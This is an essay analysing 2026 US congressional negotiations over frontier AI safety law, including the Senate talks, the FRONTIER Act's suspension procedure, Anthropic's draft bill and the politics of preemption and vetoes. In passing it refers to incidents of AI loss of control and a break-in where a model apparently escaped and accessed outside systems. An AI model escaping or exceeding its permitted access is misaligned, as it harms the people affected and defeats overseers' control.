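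The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a fuller version of the second report, places this preemption in the same part of the bill as the courts' role.

Colorado's 2024 law had also imposed a duty of reasonable care, but to prevent discrimination. Cruz had warned that the left would use state AI laws to push a "woke social agenda", yet he was willing to discuss a similar duty when it concerned weapons. This supports the narrow camp's belief that the subject of a rule affects what Republicans will consider. But the reports relied on anonymous aides and lobbyists, and Cruz had not publicly accepted the wording.

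Even within a narrow agenda, the senators may have had different harms in mind. Cruz wrote that the bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", while Klobuchar spoke of "the greatest risks posed by AI models". The summer's incidents involved cyberattacks and loss of control, which Cruz's description leaves out.

### Voluntary tests and the power to write rules

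Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, made her concerns public on 9 September. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the legislation should go. Two weeks later, Thune told Kight that Democrats had two main objections. The bill made testing models before release voluntary, and Democrats wanted it to be compulsory. Cantwell also wanted to let the Commerce Department write rules on AI, which Thune feared would give the executive branch too much power.

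The first objection matters because the companies that volunteer for tests may not be the ones that most need them. If four careful developers agree and a fifth refuses because it is racing to catch up, officials learn nothing about the fifth. If the duty of care survived in the draft, officials could still use it to demand evidence, but only if they already suspected a problem.

An agency with rulemaking power could specify which tests count as reasonable precautions under the duty of care and revise the list as models improve. Without that power, judges would probably have to decide case by case. But an agency with broad power could also add tests that Congress never discussed. Conservatives who remember that Biden's executive order mentioned discriminatory output might worry that a later administration would add tests for it, although Thune didn't give that reason.

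The two parties' positions fit the older disagreement about the size of government much better than they fit loyalty to the president, which would predict the reverse. Cantwell wanted to give more authority to a department run by Trump's appointee, while Thune wanted to withhold it from a president of his own party.

The senators also disagreed with Anthropic. They were close to proposing a bill when the disagreements put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, a short summary of a report by Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose the risks of their systems to the public. It objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions, court orders that could stop a company from doing something.

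On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks had stalled and the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress.

### The rival proposals

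Other members of Congress had bills of their own, and Anthropic circulated a draft in October.

| Proposal | Harms covered | Power over a dangerous model | Effect on state laws | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Catastrophic risks | Government could block release, subject to challenge in court (under discussion) | Would override laws on certain catastrophic risks | Two Republicans, one Democrat |
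| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Loss of control and weapons; serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets | Energy Department reviews models before release | No limit reported | One Republican, one Democrat |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | Catastrophic risks, with sections on workforce training, AI literacy and cybersecurity | Audits by licensed bodies | Three-year block on laws about AI development | Three Republicans, three Democrats |
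| FRONTIER Act, July | Catastrophic risks | Commerce secretary can suspend a model | Blocks new duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | The same six |
| Warner's bill | Risks from frontier models | Testing framework before release | No limit reported | One Democrat |
| Sanders–Casar plan | Dangers of superintelligence and advanced AI | Ban on superintelligence and a pause in development | No limit reported | One independent, one Democrat |
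| Anthropic's draft, October | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control | A federal judge can suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | None |

Like Thune, Hawley and Blumenthal tried to use the moment, asking congressional leaders for a vote on their bill and arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Their bill is the strictest of the proposals with a Republican sponsor, and it also covers some social harms. Reason opposes the bill, objecting that the Energy Department could end up nationalising a technology it considered too dangerous.

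The closest House counterpart to the Senate talks, the FRONTIER Act, began as part of a much longer draft. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It covered subjects including workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The sponsors then reworked the parts concerning the Commerce Department into a separate bill and narrowed its preemption of state law, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

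The same three Republicans and three Democrats were the lead sponsors of both versions, according to Roll Call (2026) and Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Leaving out the sections on work and education therefore neither gained nor lost a lead sponsor. This fits the earlier evidence that help for workers does little to repel Republicans, but it doesn't show how a rule on discrimination would have affected support.

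### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the bill's duties. It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which was also the general threshold in Biden's order. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess how well they control catastrophic risk. A dangerous model could then go through these steps:

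1. The outside body finds an imminent catastrophic risk and tells the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
2. The secretary can issue a provisional order that suspends the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days.
3. If the secretary makes a written finding that the risk is imminent, a final order can last 90 days. Renewing it requires a new finding.
4. The company can ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

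A company that disobeys an order could face a fine of up to $10 million a day. The bill also creates a senior Commerce Department official with "narrow" power to write rules.

Three House Republicans accepted compulsory assessments, a form of the rulemaking power that Thune resisted, and a threshold from an executive order that their party's platform had condemned. They explained their support in conservative terms. Scott Franklin of Florida liked that the bill left small companies alone, and Erin Houchin of Indiana wanted the United States to stay ahead of its adversaries. This is the most encouraging evidence for the narrow strategy in the episode, because Republicans sponsored duties much like those in the security half of Biden's order once the civil rights half was gone. But three sponsors are far short of a House majority, and the bill also offers companies a single national standard,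 which Biden's order could not.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft bill, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with the usual threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and that no other federal agency could halt it independently.

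Anthropic's proposals kept to the position Newsquawk had described, calling for more public disclosure and less power for officials. In June the government had used such power to make the company suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave officials almost no rulemaking power and made it harder for them to order a shutdown. He acknowledged that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit those two powers, since a president who disliked a company could abuse them.

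Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy as thezvi, was much harsher in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thought Anthropic was offering to override important state laws in exchange for transparency and very little enforcement, just before Democrats were likely to gain seats and demand more. In a second article, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he replied to Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino had written that the company would revise the preemption language and that it made sense for courts to apply "a meaningful standard" before halting a model. Mowshowitz answered that some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone, so officials should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.

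They also disagreed about whether the Hugging Face break-in would have triggered anything under the draft. Mowshowitz argued that it would not, because it caused neither 50 casualties nor $1 billion in damage. Cimino said that companies would have to report a model that escapes and gains access to outside systems. If Cimino is right, the company would have had to disclose the break-in, but the draft would not have let the government stop the model without showing that something far worse was imminent.

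### What stopped the Senate bill

The breadth of the agenda is the least likely of the main explanations. The senators had already limited themselves to catastrophic risk, and neither objection Thune named would have added another kind of harm. But his account gives only one side, and Cantwell may have wanted more than he mentioned, since the framework she published in October included a principle on fairness, work and children.

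Broader proposals were doing no better. In August IAPP reported that Trump and Cruz seemed reluctant to support Marsha Blackburn's package, and that the House and Senate disagreed over children's online safety, largely because the House had left out a duty of care. The narrow agenda brought Thune and Cruz into talks with a Democrat, which no broad AI bill had done, but nobody tested whether they would leave if a hiring audit were added.

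The strength of enforcement is the best-supported explanation. Thune named compulsory testing and rulemaking, Gold independently described a dispute over how far the bill should go, and the reported quarrel with Anthropic concerned injunctions. The summer's incidents probably made this dispute harder to settle, because they gave Republicans a reason to accept a bill but also led Democrats and safety advocates to expect a stronger one. In October, Bullock argued that new bills should go further than the FRONTIER Act because opinion had moved towards safety since July.

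Preemption caused more visible trouble in the House. Trahan met significant opposition over the June draft's three-year block on state laws. Bullock wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft contained the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety, but would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption. Some Republicans disliked preemption too. Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

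In the Senate, preemption may have worsened the dispute over enforcement without being a separate obstacle. A senator from California or New York might accept a weak federal law if it left her state's stronger one in place. If the federal law replaced compulsory state rules with voluntary tests, her constituents could have less protection than before. Thune did not list preemption among the Democrats' main objections, but Democrats might well have objected to it more strongly once they saw a final text.

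Congress had little time to settle any of this. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before its August recess. After the recess, the House planned to meet for only one week before the election, and the Senate for three. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026), Everett and Gold quoted John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican, who thought an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and unlikely in the lame-duck session. He still planned to ask the Senate to pass his own bill without a vote. The bill would require a "kill switch" that companies would control themselves.

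The approaching election also gave Democrats a reason to wait. When a reporter asked Cantwell whether Congress could pass something in 2026, she answered, "It's June." Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that many Democrats preferred to act after the election, when they might have more control over the result.

Whether waiting made sense depended partly on the president. Suppose a Democrat values a weak law at 40 and a strong one at 100. If she thinks a strong bill has a 50% chance of becoming law in the next Congress, waiting is worth 50 to her, and she should turn down the weak one. If she expects a veto and lowers that chance to 30%, waiting is worth 30, and the weak law looks better. But the weak bill also needs the president's signature. If she thinks Trump is as likely to veto it as to sign it, its value falls to 20, and she should wait. The calculation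 leaves out any harm that AI systems do in the meantime, which might still be a reason to accept the weak law.

Trump told reporters on 14 September that the government already had adequate powers over technology companies, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign a new law. Thune, who had spoken to him privately, believed that Trump was "not really dug in" and mainly wanted companies to work out how to secure their own systems. The administration had also considered an independent regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, according to a Bloomberg report that Lau and colleagues cite. A veto was therefore likely but not certain. The prospect of one gave both sides less reason to make painful concessions, though it didn't stop the Senate bill directly, because the negotiators never agreed on a text to send him.

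### Brad Carson's two concessions

Brad Carson of Public First Action thought supporters of regulation might have to compromise on a bill's scope and on the government's power to shut down a model. Klobuchar seems to have conceded on scope at the start, and it was not enough. If Carson is right, the next compromise should be on the shutdown power. Two versions of that compromise are the FRONTIER Act, which lets officials act at once for a limited time, and Anthropic's draft, which makes them persuade a judge. Either might reassure a Republican who fears an overbearing agency. But Thune might still reject compulsory testing, and a shutdown power is of little use if officials don't know which models are dangerous.

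Carson's advice also carries a risk for people who want a broad agenda. If sponsors drop liability and children's safety to attract Republicans, and Republicans then object to the enforcement, Democrats will have made concessions and gained nothing. They might do better to offer a narrower bill only in exchange for compulsory tests.

### The new majorities

Democrats won both houses in November, and from January they will decide which bills reach a vote. Cantwell, who held out for stronger rules in September, is likely to chair the Commerce Committee and set its agenda. National Law Review predicts that frontier safety legislation will gain momentum and that preemption will become much less likely, because Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

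Democrats also plan to add measures that the Senate negotiators left out. Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue developers when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. It would not override state law. Democrats on the tax-writing committees want to tax AI and data centres, and Ted Lieu of California has proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Some of these plans would have Congress address a wider range of harms, but liability and taxes would also impose new costs on companies, so Republican opposition to them would not prove that Republicans objected to the wider range.

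Democrats have not agreed on a single plan. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) had already described a split between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation. After the election, Democrats' proposals still ranged from NIST standards to a federal charter for AI companies, similar to a bank charter.

Democrats will still need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Thune, Cruz, Hawley and Kennedy each supported some kind of AI safety measure in 2026, and their votes would be just enough if every Democrat voted yes. But Hawley wants the government to review models before release, Thune wanted companies to volunteer for tests, and Kennedy wants companies to control the off switch. Cruz spoke only of biological and nuclear threats. A bill that satisfied all four might require so little that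 some Democrats would refuse to vote for it.

A duty to prevent discrimination would also face an obstacle in the executive branch. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement warning companies that designing chatbots to avoid discriminatory output could break federal law, according to Lau and colleagues. The commission cited Colorado's law as one that could expose companies to this risk. Trump would be very unlikely to sign a bill requiring companies to do what his own regulator was trying to discourage.

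Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a Cato Institute article, that the veto gives Congress a reason to choose light regulation. Cato would prefer light regulation anyway, but a veto is hard to override, which supports part of the argument. The annual defence bill offers another route. The House's July version already included a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents, with protection for whistleblowers, though the whole bill passed by only 216 votes to 212.

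National Law Review lists the FRONTIER Act among the bipartisan proposals that the 60-vote rule favours, along with children's safety measures and a kill switch bill by Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI, including employers that rank job applicants with it. People who want a hiring audit could therefore support the federal bill and ask their state to require the audit. This removes much of the civil rights groups' objection to a narrow law, although workers in states that refused to require an audit would gain nothing.

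Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, recommended a similar division of work at a conference in Washington on 1 December. He wanted the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. But he also criticised the FRONTIER Act for blocking some state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).
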